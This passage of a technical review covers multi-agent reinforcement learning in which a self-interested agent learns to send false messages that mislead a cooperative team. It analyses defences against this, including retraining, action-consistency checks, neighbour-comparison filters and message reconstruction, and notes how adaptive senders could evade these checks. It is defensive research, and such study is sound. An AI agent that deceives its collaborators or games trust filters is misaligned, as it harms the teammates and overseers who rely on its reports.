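Next, they replace one member with a self-interested agent $n$ that has its own parameters, $\theta^n$. Researchers had usually trained agents with different goals as separate learning systems, so no gradient could pass from one agent to another. Here the newcomer joins the team's differentiable channel. Only the newcomer trains, while $\theta^c$ stays fixed, and it follows the gradient

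$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\; A^n(s)\Big],$$

where $z$ stands for the agents' observations and the sum runs over all agents, including $n$.

The advantage $A^n$ measures how much better agent $n$ did than expected. The other factor is the direction of change in $\theta^n$ that makes agent $j$'s action $a^j$ more likely. For $j = n$, this is ordinary trial and error, in which the agent repeats actions that worked well. The other terms concern its teammates. Since $\theta^c$ is fixed, $\theta^n$ can affect their actions only through the messages that $n$ sends. If a teammate turned away from a corridor and agent $n$ then did better than expected, the update changes $n$'s messages to make the teammate more likely to turn away in that situation.

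The cooperative team learns by the same formula, with the sum of all agents' advantages in place of $A^n$ and $\theta^c$ in place of $\theta^n$. Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that the self-interested version converges to a local maximum of agent $n$'s expected return, under standard conditions on the learning rates and the value estimate. Their experiments used a variant of PPO.

Training this sender requires its teammates' network parameters, because the gradient passes back through their networks. The attacker of Xue and colleagues, by contrast, only tries out messages and sees the reward. On the scale of Mitchell and colleagues, this sender is naive because it knows how its teammates encode and act but faces no defence. It learns new movements as well as new messages, and either could cause a fall in the team's return. To separate the two effects, Blumenkamp and Prorok ran a second version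 in which this agent cannot send messages to the others.

### Three tasks and their results

In the coverage task, six agents explore a grid of 24 by 24 cells, 40% of which are obstacles. An agent earns a reward of 1 for entering a cell that no agent has covered yet. It observes only its own coverage, so it needs messages to learn where the others have been. The split coverage task uses a grid of the same size, divided down the middle by a wall with a single gap. The six agents start on the left and earn rewards only for cells on the right.

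In the path-planning task, 16 agents move on a 12-by-12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Each agent has a goal cell and earns 1 for every step it spends there, up to 50 per episode. Two agents can't occupy the same cell, and none observes the others' positions, so they depend on messages to keep out of each other's way.

The table gives the average return per agent over 100 test episodes.

| Task and group | Team only, with messages | Team only, no messages | Newcomer sends messages | Newcomer silent | After the team retrains |
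|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, cooperative | 67.1 | 63.2 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage, self-interested | – | – | 103.7 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage, cooperative | 52.9 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage, self-interested | – | – | 90.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
| Path planning, cooperative | 29.1 | 22.4 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Path planning, self-interested | – | – | 37.7 | 17.8 | 5.6 |

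*The newcomer sends messages in the last column too. Standard deviations range from 0.5 to 11.0 for the cooperative agents and from 6.8 to 21.1 for the self-interested one.*

Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning, compared with staying silent. The cooperative agents' return fell most in path planning, from 29.1 to 8.9. Adding a silent self-interested agent lowered their return by only about one point, so its messages caused nearly all of the drop. A team with no communication earned 22.4, more than the cooperative agents earned when they received these messages.

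In path planning, the newcomer's messages raised its own return by about 20 and lowered that of each of its 15 teammates by about 19, a total loss of roughly 287 for the teammates. A sender that gives no weight to other agents' rewards has no reason to avoid sending such messages.

In the coverage tasks, the newcomer took reward that would have gone to its teammates. In split coverage, the returns of all six agents sum to 264.9 when the newcomer sends messages and 265.1 when it is silent. The group covers the same number of cells either way, but the messages change which agents collect them. A tester who recorded only the sum of returns would have missed the attack. When agents have separate rewards, a test therefore needs to report the protected agents' return separately from the suspect sender's.

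The same arithmetic shows a problem in the first column. Six agents averaging 52.9 would have covered about 317 cells, but the right half of the grid has at most 288. It looks as though someone divided the total by five instead of six, which would make the true average about 44. The coverage task has the same problem. Comparing the silent newcomer with the one that sends messages avoids it, because both figures average over the same five cooperative agents. In that comparison, false messages reduced the five agents' return by 22% in coverage and 27% in split coverage.

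The standard deviations measure variation between episodes, so they don't show how a second training run would turn out. But the effect is large in all three tasks, and a later rerun of the coverage task, described below, also indicated that the newcomer's messages caused most of the damage.

### Decoding the messages

A change in the team's behaviour does not prove that the messages were false, so Blumenkamp and Prorok translated them. They recorded the cooperative agents' observations with the vectors that encoded them, trained an interpreter network to recover each observation from its vector, and then applied the network to the newcomer's messages.

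The interpreter recovered what the cooperative agents had observed, but for the newcomer it produced maps that did not match the cells the newcomer had covered and, in path planning, a goal that was not the newcomer's. On a measure of the match where 1 is perfect, the cooperative agents scored 0.82 in coverage and 1.00 in path planning, while the newcomer scored 0.29 and 0.32.

Even if the newcomer had learned a different code in which its messages were true, they could still mislead its teammates, whose networks stayed fixed and still interpreted messages in the old code. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an interpreter on the output of the graph layer, which holds each agent's picture of what the whole team has covered. With the newcomer's messages switched on, these pictures contained false information. Falsely reporting an area as covered can increase the newcomer's reward because teammates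 then have little reason to go there, and the newcomer can collect its cells later.

This check requires access to the agents' observations and messages, which the team's owner has. It is worth running after any test with a trained sender, because it shows which false beliefs the receivers will act on.

### Why competition for resources matters

Blumenkamp and Prorok repeated split coverage with one change, placing the newcomer alone in the left half and the cooperative team in the right half. The agents could not cross between the halves, but their communication links remained intact. The newcomer learned to cover its own half, and the team's return stayed level throughout. In testing, the results were the same with and without the newcomer's messages. When the newcomer was put in the right half with the team, its messages affected the results again.

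This follows from the gradient. If nothing a teammate does can change agent $n$'s reward, then $A^n$ is unrelated to the teammate's action $a^j$. The teammate's term in the sum then averages to zero, because its actions coincide with good outcomes for $n$ only by chance. Training therefore doesn't consistently push the messages towards misleading anyone.

The newcomer's messages may still be unreliable. The encoder that writes them also feeds its choice of action, so the messages can change as a side effect when the newcomer learns to move differently. No harm from this appeared in the experiment, but the team in the right half had little need for information from the left half.

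A fairly easy first check for a defender is therefore whether an outside agent on the channel can earn more if the team acts differently. Robots that share corridors or chargers compete even if their owners have unrelated businesses. A lack of competition protects the team only against self-interested agents, since the agent that Xue and colleagues train is rewarded for lowering the team's return and doesn't need to compete with the team for anything else.

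### Whether retraining counts as a defence

In the last step, Blumenkamp and Prorok let the cooperative team resume training with the newcomer present. The team recovered almost completely. Its return in path planning rose from 8.9 to 27.1, and the newcomer's fell from 37.7 to 5.6.

In every task, the newcomer then earned less than it had when silent. If the team had only learned to ignore its messages, we would expect the newcomer to earn about as much as a silent agent. Perhaps the team learned to use the false messages, since a sender that misreports in a regular way still reveals information. A simpler explanation is that the newcomer had learned to move in ways that earned reward only while its teammates were misled. The averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and in path planning the newcomer's return varied a great deal between episodes.

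In Blumenkamp and Prorok's path-planning experiment, the self-interested sender cut its teammates' return by 68% compared with staying silent. Xue and colleagues dismissed this work in 2022, calling the attack inefficient because it was not designed to do harm. A sender trained to do harm might well do more. They also complained that Blumenkamp and Prorok "merely retrain the models to adapt to the attacks". Their description of the experiment mistook the learned messages for random noise and placed it in competitive games, although the receivers were a cooperative team. Sun and colleagues, also in 2022, correctly describe self-interested agents that hurt others in a cooperative game.

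The complaint about retraining is better founded. Retraining worked against the sender that was present, and it needed no new module. But Blumenkamp and Prorok do not report training the newcomer again after the team was retrained. The newcomer had learned its messages against the old team, so the result shows only that the retrained team resists an attack designed for the old one. Xue and colleagues point out that a filter can quickly lose its effect once attackers adjust to it, and the same reasoning applies to a retrained team. Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to future work to train both sides together and see where that training would settle.

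Research on two-agent games gives some reason to expect trouble. Czempin (2022) discusses attackers in simulated robotics that were trained against a fixed opponent and beat strong policies learned by self-play, even though self-play might be expected to make policies robust. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition (2022)* treats overfitting to one opponent as the main danger of adapting to it, and reduces it by training against a regularised model of that opponent. Neither work concerns messages, so the parallel is only suggestive.

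A tester can check whether one round of retraining was enough by freezing the retrained team and training the newcomer again from several random starts. If the newcomer again learns messages that increase its own reward, the team needs more retraining. This check takes a lot of computing. In path planning, the team trained for 16 million steps and the newcomer for 35 million; in split coverage, they trained for 2 million and 15 million. The tester should also put the original honest agent back and measure clean performance, in case the team has learned to discount honest messages too. A later section covers training against many different attackers, which extends this approach.

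### Comparing a sender's actions with its messages

Retraining requires access to the attacker. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) proposes a defence that works during an episode and needs no further training. In psychology, theory of mind means reasoning about what others believe and intend. Here, a receiver works out what it would do if it had made the observation that the sender reports.

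The defence requires agents to send their observations, which a receiver can feed into its own policy. It then compares the action its policy would choose with the action it sees the sender take. Exact agreement would be too strict a test, because two actions may be almost equally good, so Piazza and Behzadan also use the team's learned value function. With $o'$ for the reported observation and $a$ for the sender's action, the action counts as consistent if

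$$\max_{a'} A(o', a') - A(o', a) \le \rho,$$

where $A$ is the learned advantage of an action and $\rho$ is a threshold. An agent that reports open ground to its left and then walks right into a dead end would fail this check.

Each receiver counts every other agent's consistent actions ($n_{con}$) and inconsistent actions ($n_{inc}$), and keeps a probability of trusting that agent, which starts at 1. This probability rises by $s \cdot n_{con}/t$ after an action that matches the receiver's own choice and falls by $s \cdot n_{inc}/t$ after one that doesn't, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $s$ sets how fast trust changes. With $s = 0.5$, an agent whose second inconsistent action comes at step 10 loses 0.1, while an agent whose ninth comes at that step loses 0.45. A well-behaved sender therefore loses little trust for a single inconsistent action, but the penalty grows as such actions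 accumulate. The record lasts for only one episode.

Piazza and Behzadan tested the defence by rerunning the coverage experiment. They trained a team of five agents, then trained a self-interested agent against the fixed team, and then trained the team again with the self-interested agent fixed. Each stage lasted 6 million steps. They evaluated three cooperative agents together with the self-interested one. The team performed about as well when the self-interested agent passed on correct messages as when it sent none, so Piazza and Behzadan attributed most of the damage to false messages.

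Piazza and Behzadan compared their theory-of-mind defence with a message filter, a network that learns what the team's normal messages look like and rejects unusual ones. Before the team retrained, the two defences gave similar coverage. Afterwards, the filter became ineffective, while the theory-of-mind defence worked as well as before. Piazza and Behzadan think retraining changed the cooperative agents' messages, so the filter classified many of them as abnormal. If they are right, anyone who retrains a team in response to an attack should also retrain its message filter.

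The result is weaker evidence of protection than it may seem. The filter was a simpler version of the kind Mitchell and colleagues developed, and nobody updated it after the messages changed. Retraining alone had also neutralised the newcomer's messages in the original experiment, so a defence that still works after retraining may have little left to defend against. The theory-of-mind defence also flagged cooperative agents as untrustworthy more often than it failed to flag the self-interested one. Some of these false alarms may arise because a sender's action also depends on messages from its own neighbours, which the receiver may not have seen.

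The defence also has requirements that many teams cannot meet. Receivers have to see what senders do and have the senders' policy or one like it. Piazza and Behzadan also assume that a third party can verify each agent's location. Sending observations in readable form removes some of the freedom agents normally have in a learned protocol to decide what to encode.

An adaptive attacker could get around the check by learning to send a false observation that justifies the move it was going to make anyway. Many false observations would do this, because an agent on this grid can only move in one of four directions or wait. Piazza and Behzadan kept the self-interested agent fixed rather than training it against their defence. *AVCORP (2026)*, which deals with the deception of AI agents more generally, describes the contest between deceiver and investigator as a reciprocal escalation, because the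 investigator has to model how the deceiver models the investigator.

Later work has developed the idea in two ways. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, by Parada and Angeloudis, combines a theory-of-mind predictor with a trust-based check that validates messages in cooperative driving. *The Power in Communication*, by Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), protects agents during training by limiting how much power they can have over one another through communication.

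## Filtering messages by comparing neighbours' observations

A receiver that cannot watch what a sender does can still compare the sender's message with those of other nearby agents. Agents close together see overlapping parts of the world, so the closer they are, the more their honest messages should agree. In the predator game, two predators side by side share six of the nine cells each can see. If one reports a prey in those six cells and the other reports none, at least one message is false.

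Mitchell and colleagues built a filter on this idea in 2020. The receiver needs a model of how likely a set of messages would be if all the senders were honest, given where they are. Learned messages have no readable content, so the receiver can't directly check whether two of them refer to the same prey.

### Messages that encode observations

Each agent compresses its observation with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder maps the observation $o_i$ to a normal distribution over a short latent vector $z_i$, and the decoder approximately reconstructs the observation from a sample of $z_i$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder for producing distributions far from a prior, the distribution of $z_i$ before the observation is known. The agent's message is the encoder's output, a mean and a standard deviation for each entry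 of $z_i$.

In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the prior treats every latent vector as an independent draw. That would be wrong for neighbours who look at the same scene, so Mitchell and colleagues use a Gaussian process as the prior instead. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A kernel computes the covariance of these values from the points. Here the points are the agents' positions $\mathbf{X}$ and the values are their latent vectors $\mathbf{Z}$:

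$$P(\mathbf{Z} \mid \mathbf{X}) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{0}, K(\mathbf{X})\big).$$

The kernel $K$ contains a neural network that takes the relative position of two agents and outputs the covariances between their latent vectors. The network learns from observations and positions recorded in honest runs, so nobody has to specify how similar two views should be at a given distance. It needs no examples of attacks, unlike the methods in a later section that learn to estimate reliability from corrupted messages.

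The kernel guarantees a valid covariance matrix only for pairs of agents. For larger groups, Mitchell and colleagues relied on the trained network to produce valid matrices, and found that it almost always did after training converged.

### Three explanations for a message

The receiver considers three hypotheses about each sender:

- Truth ($H_0$): the sender's latent vector comes from the same draw of the Gaussian process as those of the other truthful agents, so it correlates with theirs as their positions predict.
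- Plausible lie ($H_1$): the sender describes a scene that could exist, but the latent vector comes from a separate draw and has nothing to do with what the neighbours see.
- Implausible lie ($H_2$): the latent vector comes from a distribution so wide that it is practically uniform, which covers messages unlike anything an honest agent would send.

The first two hypotheses differ only in the correlations. Suppose that each latent vector is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, that the encoder is certain of it, and that two agents stand so close that the correlation between their numbers is 0.9. The receiver's own number is 1, and it takes this as true. If the sender reports 1, the log-likelihood of truth is about 1.3 higher than that of a plausible lie. If the sender reports −1, it is about 8.2 lower. Checking each message on its own would flag neither report, because 1 and −1 are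 both one standard deviation from the mean.

Real messages describe distributions, and the receiver never sees the other agents' observations $\mathbf{O}$, so it has to approximate the likelihoods. Let $h$ be a joint hypothesis that assigns one of the three explanations to every agent in the neighbourhood. The theory of variational autoencoders gives the identity

$$\log P(\mathbf{O} \mid \mathbf{X}, h) = D\big(Q \,\|\, P(\mathbf{Z} \mid \mathbf{O}, h)\big) - D\big(Q \,\|\, P(\mathbf{Z} \mid \mathbf{X}, h)\big) + \mathbb{E}_Q \log P(\mathbf{O} \mid \mathbf{Z}),$$

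where $Q$ is the distribution that the messages describe and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The last term depends only on the decoder and is the same for every $h$. The first term is the encoder's approximation error. Nobody can compute it exactly, but training keeps it small, and Mitchell and colleagues treat it as constant across hypotheses. They concede that this is harder to justify for implausible lies.

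Only the middle term still distinguishes the hypotheses. The receiver can calculate it from the messages and relative positions alone. A hypothesis scores well if the latent vectors it predicts are close to those in the messages.

### From likelihoods to a weight

Bayes' theorem combines each likelihood with a prior probability for the hypothesis. The weight that receiver $i$ gives to sender $j$ is the total posterior probability of all the joint hypotheses under which $j$ is truthful:

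$$c_i(j) = \frac{\sum_{h:\, j \text{ truthful}} P(\mathbf{O} \mid \mathbf{X}, h)\, P(h)}{\sum_{h} P(\mathbf{O} \mid \mathbf{X}, h)\, P(h)}.$$

The paper's version of this formula puts the denominator's sum inside an exponential, so a filter implemented from it would multiply the hypotheses' probabilities instead of adding them.

An invented example shows how the weight behaves. Suppose that only one sender is in doubt, that the two kinds of lie count as one, and that the prior probability of truth is 0.9. If the log-likelihoods are −12 for truth and −5 for a lie, the weight is

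$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-12}}{0.9\,e^{-12} + 0.1\,e^{-5}} \approx 0.008.$$

The messages are about 1,100 times as likely under a lie as under truth, which easily overcomes the prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of truth. With log-likelihoods of −4 for truth and −6 for a lie, the same calculation gives a weight of about 0.985.

The weight then enters the graph layer as a factor on each neighbour's contribution:

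$$f_i = \sigma\Big(h_0(z_i) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{c_i(j)}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_i||\mathcal{N}_j|}}\, h_1(z_j)\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal{N}_i|$ is the number of agents in $i$'s neighbourhood, including $i$ itself. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary layer. If one of them is close to 0, that sender's message has almost no effect. The weight takes the place of an attention weight, but it measures the probability of honesty instead of relevance.

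The hypotheses allow for the receiver's own message being wrong, since its sensor could be broken. The receiver therefore needs a third agent's observation to tell which of two disagreeing agents is wrong. With only two agents, the sender's weight would fall only to about one half.

The number of joint hypotheses grows with the number of agents and the number of liars the receiver allows for. There are 13 for six agents with at most one liar, and 577 for eight agents with up to three. Each hypothesis needs its own likelihood, but the communication range limits the size of a neighbourhood, which keeps the computation manageable for small groups.

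### The image task

In the first experiment, which involved no reinforcement learning, six agents had to decide whether a picture showed an aeroplane or a car. The pictures came from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images, with 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Each agent saw a nine-by-nine-pixel patch at a random position and exchanged messages with all the others. Only about 40% of pairs of random patches would overlap, so the filter probably also relied on more general similarities, such as sky appearing in several parts of the same picture.

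Mitchell and colleagues adjusted the priors until honest agents received an average weight of 0.9. They then made one agent non-cooperative and tested one example attack from each of the four levels of knowledge introduced earlier. The agent used a small network that learned to alter its honest message. The team's loss measures how wrong its classifications are. Without an attack, it averaged 0.508, and the filter raised it by only 0.1%.

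| Sender | Loss added without the filter | Share the filter removed | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty | 0.024 | 33% | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Naive | 2.934 | 99.7% | 50.2% | 75.2% |
| Cautious | 0.314 | 97.5% | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Omniscient | 0.174 | 15% | – | 63.5% |

The filter gave the faulty sender's messages consistently low weights, so the low share for this sender does not reflect a failure of detection. Its messages had done little damage before filtering, and part of the damage that remained may come from losing one agent's view, which no filter can restore.

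The seemingly most impressive result, for the naive sender, is poor evidence for comparing neighbours, because two simpler filters tested by Mitchell and colleagues also removed more than 99% of that sender's damage. One rejected any message whose magnitude exceeded a threshold, and the other checked whether each message was plausible on its own. A sender that doesn't account for a filter sends such extreme messages that almost any check will catch them.

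The cautious sender is the better test because it keeps its messages within the normal range. The magnitude filter gave its messages full weight, and accuracy was only 56.3%. The filter that checked each message separately did no better. Under it, this sender added 0.312 to the loss, compared with 0.008 under the Gaussian-process filter. This is good evidence that the correlations between neighbours reveal false messages that checking each message separately misses.

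The filter removed only 15% of the added loss from the omniscient sender, which trained with the filter in place. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this figure understates the protection, because a sender has to make its false messages less extreme to get past the filter. They suggest judging a filter by the damage that the strongest successful attack does. By that measure, the filter reduced the added loss by about 95%, from 2.934 to 0.148.

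The argument is sound, but the choice of loss exaggerates the filter's benefit. This kind of loss grows very large when a classifier is confident and wrong, as it was under the naive attack. The worst attack lowered the team's accuracy by about 25 percentage points without the filter and 13 with it. The filter prevented about half of the wrong answers that the worst attack caused, which is useful but much less than 95%. Both figures depend on a single trained example of an omniscient sender, and a better one might do more harm.

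Defenders have to set the maximum number of agents sending false messages in advance. Mitchell and colleagues varied this limit in a team of eight agents with cautious senders.

| False senders | Accuracy, limit of one | Accuracy, limit of two | Accuracy, limit of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 76.8% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Two | 57.8% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| Three | 52.2% | 53.6% | 70.7% |

Setting the limit too low nearly removes the protection, while setting it too high lowers accuracy by a point or two. A defender who can handle the extra computation should choose a generous limit.

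### The coverage task

The second experiment used the coverage task from the previous section. In some runs, one of the six agents was self-interested. This time, each agent saw an area of 16 by 16 cells and could communicate over a distance of 16. Two agents close enough to communicate therefore almost always saw some of the same cells, which suited the filter well.

Mitchell and colleagues trained the autoencoder and the kernel on recordings of a cooperative team. They then froze the autoencoder and trained a new team that used its output as messages. As an alternative defence, they replaced the sum over neighbours with the median across neighbours for each entry, which a single extreme message can hardly change.

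The table shows the percentage of free cells that agents had covered after 58 and 345 steps. Six agents that wasted no moves would need 58 steps to cover every free cell, and a single perfect agent would need 345.

| Team and defence | Each cooperative agent, step 58 | Each cooperative agent, step 345 | Self-interested agent, step 58 | Self-interested agent, step 345 | Whole team, step 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
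| All cooperative, no filter | 12.0 | 16.4 | – | – | 71.9 |
| All cooperative, filter | 11.7 | 16.4 | – | – | 70.4 |
| All cooperative, median | 8.5 | 16.4 | – | – | 50.9 |
| All cooperative, no messages | 7.6 | 16.3 | – | – | 45.9 |
| Naive sender, no filter | 5.8 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| Naive sender, filter | 11.3 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 64.9 |
| Sender trained against the median, median | 8.4 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 26.3 | 55.9 |
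| Omniscient sender, no filter | 7.4 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 34.7 | 52.6 |
| Omniscient sender, filter | 8.3 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 56.5 |

*Averages over 100 episodes. Standard deviations for individual cooperative agents range from 3 to 8 points.*

The filter almost completely protected the cooperative agents from the naive sender. By step 58, they had each covered 11.3% of the cells, close to the 11.7% in an all-cooperative team, and the self-interested agent ended up covering fewer cells than they did. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the team's remaining shortfall to the way this agent moved.

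The omniscient sender got around most of this protection. Cooperative agents with the filter covered 8.3% each by step 58, only slightly more than agents that sent no messages. The self-interested agent still covered more than twice as much as each of them by step 345. The filter did limit the harm this sender's messages could do, since the strongest attack on an unprotected team had cut the cooperative agents' share to 5.8%.

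The median did as well as the filter in the worst case. When Mitchell and colleagues trained a sender with the median in place, the cooperative agents covered 8.4% each by step 58 and 14.4% by step 345, compared with 8.3% and 13.4% for the filter under its own omniscient sender. These differences are well within the variation between agents. The filter's advantage is that it performs better when every agent is honest, since the median reduces an honest team's early coverage by more than a quarter.

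Even that advantage may be exaggerated, because the cooperative team learned with sums and switched to the median only for the test. A team trained with medians might do better. The layer also divides each message by the size of the neighbourhood before summing. If the test kept that scaling, the median was several times smaller than the input the team had learned to use.

The omniscient sender was not the strongest possible attacker either, because it was penalised during training for straying from its honest message and trained in a setting where every agent could compare messages with all the others. In the test, agents could communicate only within range. A sender trained under those conditions might learn to exploit moments when few honest neighbours are nearby.

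### What the filter needs from a team

The filter can only check information about observations. Mitchell and colleagues assume that agents communicate solely to pool what they see, so their messages come from an encoder trained to reconstruct observations, not to raise the return. In CommNet or TarMAC, a message can also carry memories or something like a plan, which need not match between nearby agents. To add the filter to such a team, a defender has to replace its messages and retrain the agents. In the coverage task, this caused no measurable loss of performance.

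Receivers must also know each sender's position relative to their own. The kernel uses this position to calculate how much two messages should agree, so a sender that can fake its position can control how strict the comparison is. If it claims to be far from everyone else, the expected correlation may drop to zero. The truth and a plausible lie then explain any message equally well, so the weight returns to its high prior value.

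The same thing happens to honest agents whose views have little in common. Two predators three columns apart on their grid share no cells. A distant predator's message is more useful because it describes cells the receiver cannot see, but this also leaves the receiver with little to check it against. A sender can also tell the truth about everything its neighbours see and lie only about the rest. Every defence based on overlapping views has this problem, and better modelling of the correlations cannot remove it.

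All cooperative agents in these experiments share one encoder and one policy. A mixed team, such as drones and ground robots, would need a model of how their different observations relate. The weights also require an aggregation step that adds up the neighbours' messages, such as the graph layer here. They could multiply the terms of any weighted sum, but there is no obvious way to apply them in a network that takes each message as a separate input.

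In the model, both kinds of lie are independent of everything else, including other lies. If two corrupted senders instead agree on the same false scene, their messages support each other as honest ones would. A receiver whose only other neighbour is honest might then trust the corrupted senders and reject the honest one. The test with three false senders does not show how well the filter handles senders that coordinate.

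In Piazza and Behzadan's experiment, a filter stopped working after the team retrained. That filter rejected messages whose magnitude exceeded a threshold, like the weakest alternative in the image task, and did not compare neighbours, so the result is weaker evidence about this method than it appears. In the coverage design of Mitchell and colleagues, the encoder stays frozen while the policy learns, so it would encode a given observation the same way after the team retrained. Retraining could still lead agents into situations unlike any the kernel was trained on, and nobody has tested how much that matters.

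### The claim that it targets random attacks

Xue and colleagues described this filter as a defence against random attacks and said it was unclear how well it performs against deliberately designed ones. The experiments had already tested it against such attacks, because only the faulty sender resembles a random attack and all the other senders learned their messages.

Sun and colleagues accurately describe the filter as computing the probability that each partner is truthful, and note that it has no guarantee against adaptive attackers. As Mitchell and colleagues themselves explain, this is because a capable sender can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to, so no filter that leaves honest teams almost unaffected can catch every attack.

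### Consistency checks in later work

Since 2020, the idea has spread mainly in shared perception for vehicles, where cars combine camera or laser data to see around obstacles. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes ROBOSAC, which combines data from random subsets of teammates and compares each result with what the vehicle sees alone, to find a subset without attackers. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) likewise measures the difference between the objects a vehicle detects alone and those it detects with its collaborators' help. Such methods must produce and check several possible results. *CP-Guard+* (2025) criticises the computing time this takes and proposes looking for signs of manipulation directly in the data vehicles exchange.

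*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) addresses two weaknesses of the 2020 filter. Its system uses laser data to estimate which areas each agent can see, including what other objects block from view, so an honest agent loses no trust for missing a car behind a lorry. It also carries its estimate of each agent's trustworthiness from one time step to the next, whereas Mitchell and colleagues judge each time step separately. In simulated city traffic, weighting each agent's data by trust removed 94% of the error that attacks had added, and the system identified compromised agents with nearly 90% accuracy. However, its agents exchange lists of objects and their positions, so the system does not have to interpret learned vectors.

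Where agents' views do not overlap, a defender needs other evidence. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) studies traffic lights that learn to communicate, each controlling its own junction. Its detector summarises how each light moves between situations and actions, adds statistics on which neighbours it chooses to communicate with, and flags the lights that differ most from the rest. On a grid of 100 junctions, with a tenth of the lights stuck on one phase, the detector ranked a faulty light as more suspicious than an honest one in about 98% of pairs. On a grid of 25, with a tenth of the lights receiving inverted queue data, the figure was 84%. Murimi tested only fixed faults and simple scripted attacks, so these results correspond to the faulty sender in the image task and do not show how well the detector would do against a sender trained to avoid it.

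## Detecting and rebuilding false messages

The Gaussian-process filter gives a suspect message less weight, so the receiver loses what the sender saw. In 2022 Xue and colleagues tried to recover that information with a filter that flags false-looking messages and replaces each with an estimate of the true message. The filter needs examples of attacks, but it doesn't need the agents' positions or overlapping views, and the team keeps its own messages and policies.

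### The two stages

The filter works on messages before the aggregation step combines them. A detector, $h_d$, takes one message $m_i$ and outputs the probability that it needs repair. The filter flags the message at random with that probability. A reconstructor, $g_r$, turns each flagged message into a new vector of the same length, while other messages pass through unchanged. Both networks have three layers of 64 units each.

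In the team of three predators, suppose one entry of a message should be 1 but the attacker sends 5. A CommNet receiver averages two messages, so the false one shifts the average by 2. If the detector flags it and the reconstructor outputs 1.2, the error in the average falls to 0.1.

Neither network takes the receiver's observations or the other senders' messages as input, so the filter treats identical vectors alike, whoever sent them and whenever they arrive. If an attacker replays a message that an honest agent sent ten steps earlier, nothing in the vector marks it as false. Comparing neighbours' messages could still catch it.

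### What the filter learns from

Xue and colleagues train both networks together by maximising

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{J}(\theta_d, \theta_r) = {} & \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big] \\ & + \beta_1\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log h_d(y_i \mid m_i)\Big] - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(\hat m_i - g_r(m_i)\big)^2\Big],\end{aligned}$$

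where $\theta_d$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameters of the detector and the reconstructor.

The top line is the attacker's PPO objective with the team's reward instead of its negative. The action is now the decision $x_i$ to flag message $i$ or let it pass. The advantage $A_i$, the ratio $\rho_i$ and the clip work as before, so decisions that turn out well for the team become more likely for similar messages.

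The term with $\beta_1$ uses the true label $y_i$, which records whether message $i$ was false. If the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is about −0.1, and at a probability of 0.1 it is about −2.3. Xue and colleagues added this term because reward alone gave the detector too little guidance in a large space of messages, and training could settle on a poor solution. The label term can improve without improving the return, as when the detector flags a false message that changes nobody's action.

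The term with $\beta_2$ trains the reconstructor by penalising the squared distance between the rebuilt message and $\hat m_i$, the message the sender would have sent without the attack. The training data also includes honest messages, which the reconstructor should return unchanged. A well-trained reconstructor therefore does little damage when the detector flags an honest message by mistake.

The parameters $\theta_r$ appear only in this last term, so the return doesn't train the reconstructor directly. An error in an entry that receivers ignore adds as much to that term as an equal error in the entry that determines their action.

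Labels and original messages are easy to get in a simulator, where the defender runs the attacker and can store each message before and after the change. Recordings of a real attack would usually contain neither. Once trained, the filter needs only the messages, but its performance depends on how closely the simulated attacker resembles the real one.

The Gaussian-process filter avoids this dependence by learning from recordings of honest communication. Murimi's 2026 traffic-light detector also needs no labelled attacks. It can cut a suspect agent's communication links, instead of rebuilding its messages, without retraining the team. But in the experiments, Murimi gave the detector the true share of faulty lights, which an operator would have to guess.

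### What rebuilding can recover

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, call the approach "not quite practical". They argue that a useful message contains information the receiver doesn't have, and that an attacker may have replaced that message entirely. They did not test the filter, but their objection is sound for some attacks.

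Under a squared-error penalty, the reconstructor's best output is the average of the original messages that could have produced the received vector. Suppose one entry of an honest message is 1 when prey is near and −1 when it isn't, equally often. If the attacker adds 3, receivers get 4 or 2, and the reconstructor can learn to subtract 3. If the attacker always sends 5, the original can't be recovered, and the best output is 0, which corresponds to neither case. If the attacker swaps 1 and −1, the change would be easy to undo, but the detector can't pick out the false messages because they look exactly like honest ones.

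Xue and colleagues don't give a value for $\omega$, the weight an attacker uses to blend its own vector into the honest message, so it isn't clear how much of the honest message remained in their experiments.

### Tests on three communication methods

Xue and colleagues froze each of the attackers described earlier, which were trained to lower the team's return, and trained a filter against it. They chose CommNet to represent communication with delays, TarMAC for communication within local groups and NDQ for communication at a cost.

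On CommNet, the predators' return rose back towards its clean level in both versions of the game. The TarMAC results include exact figures for the small (easy) and large (hard) traffic junctions.

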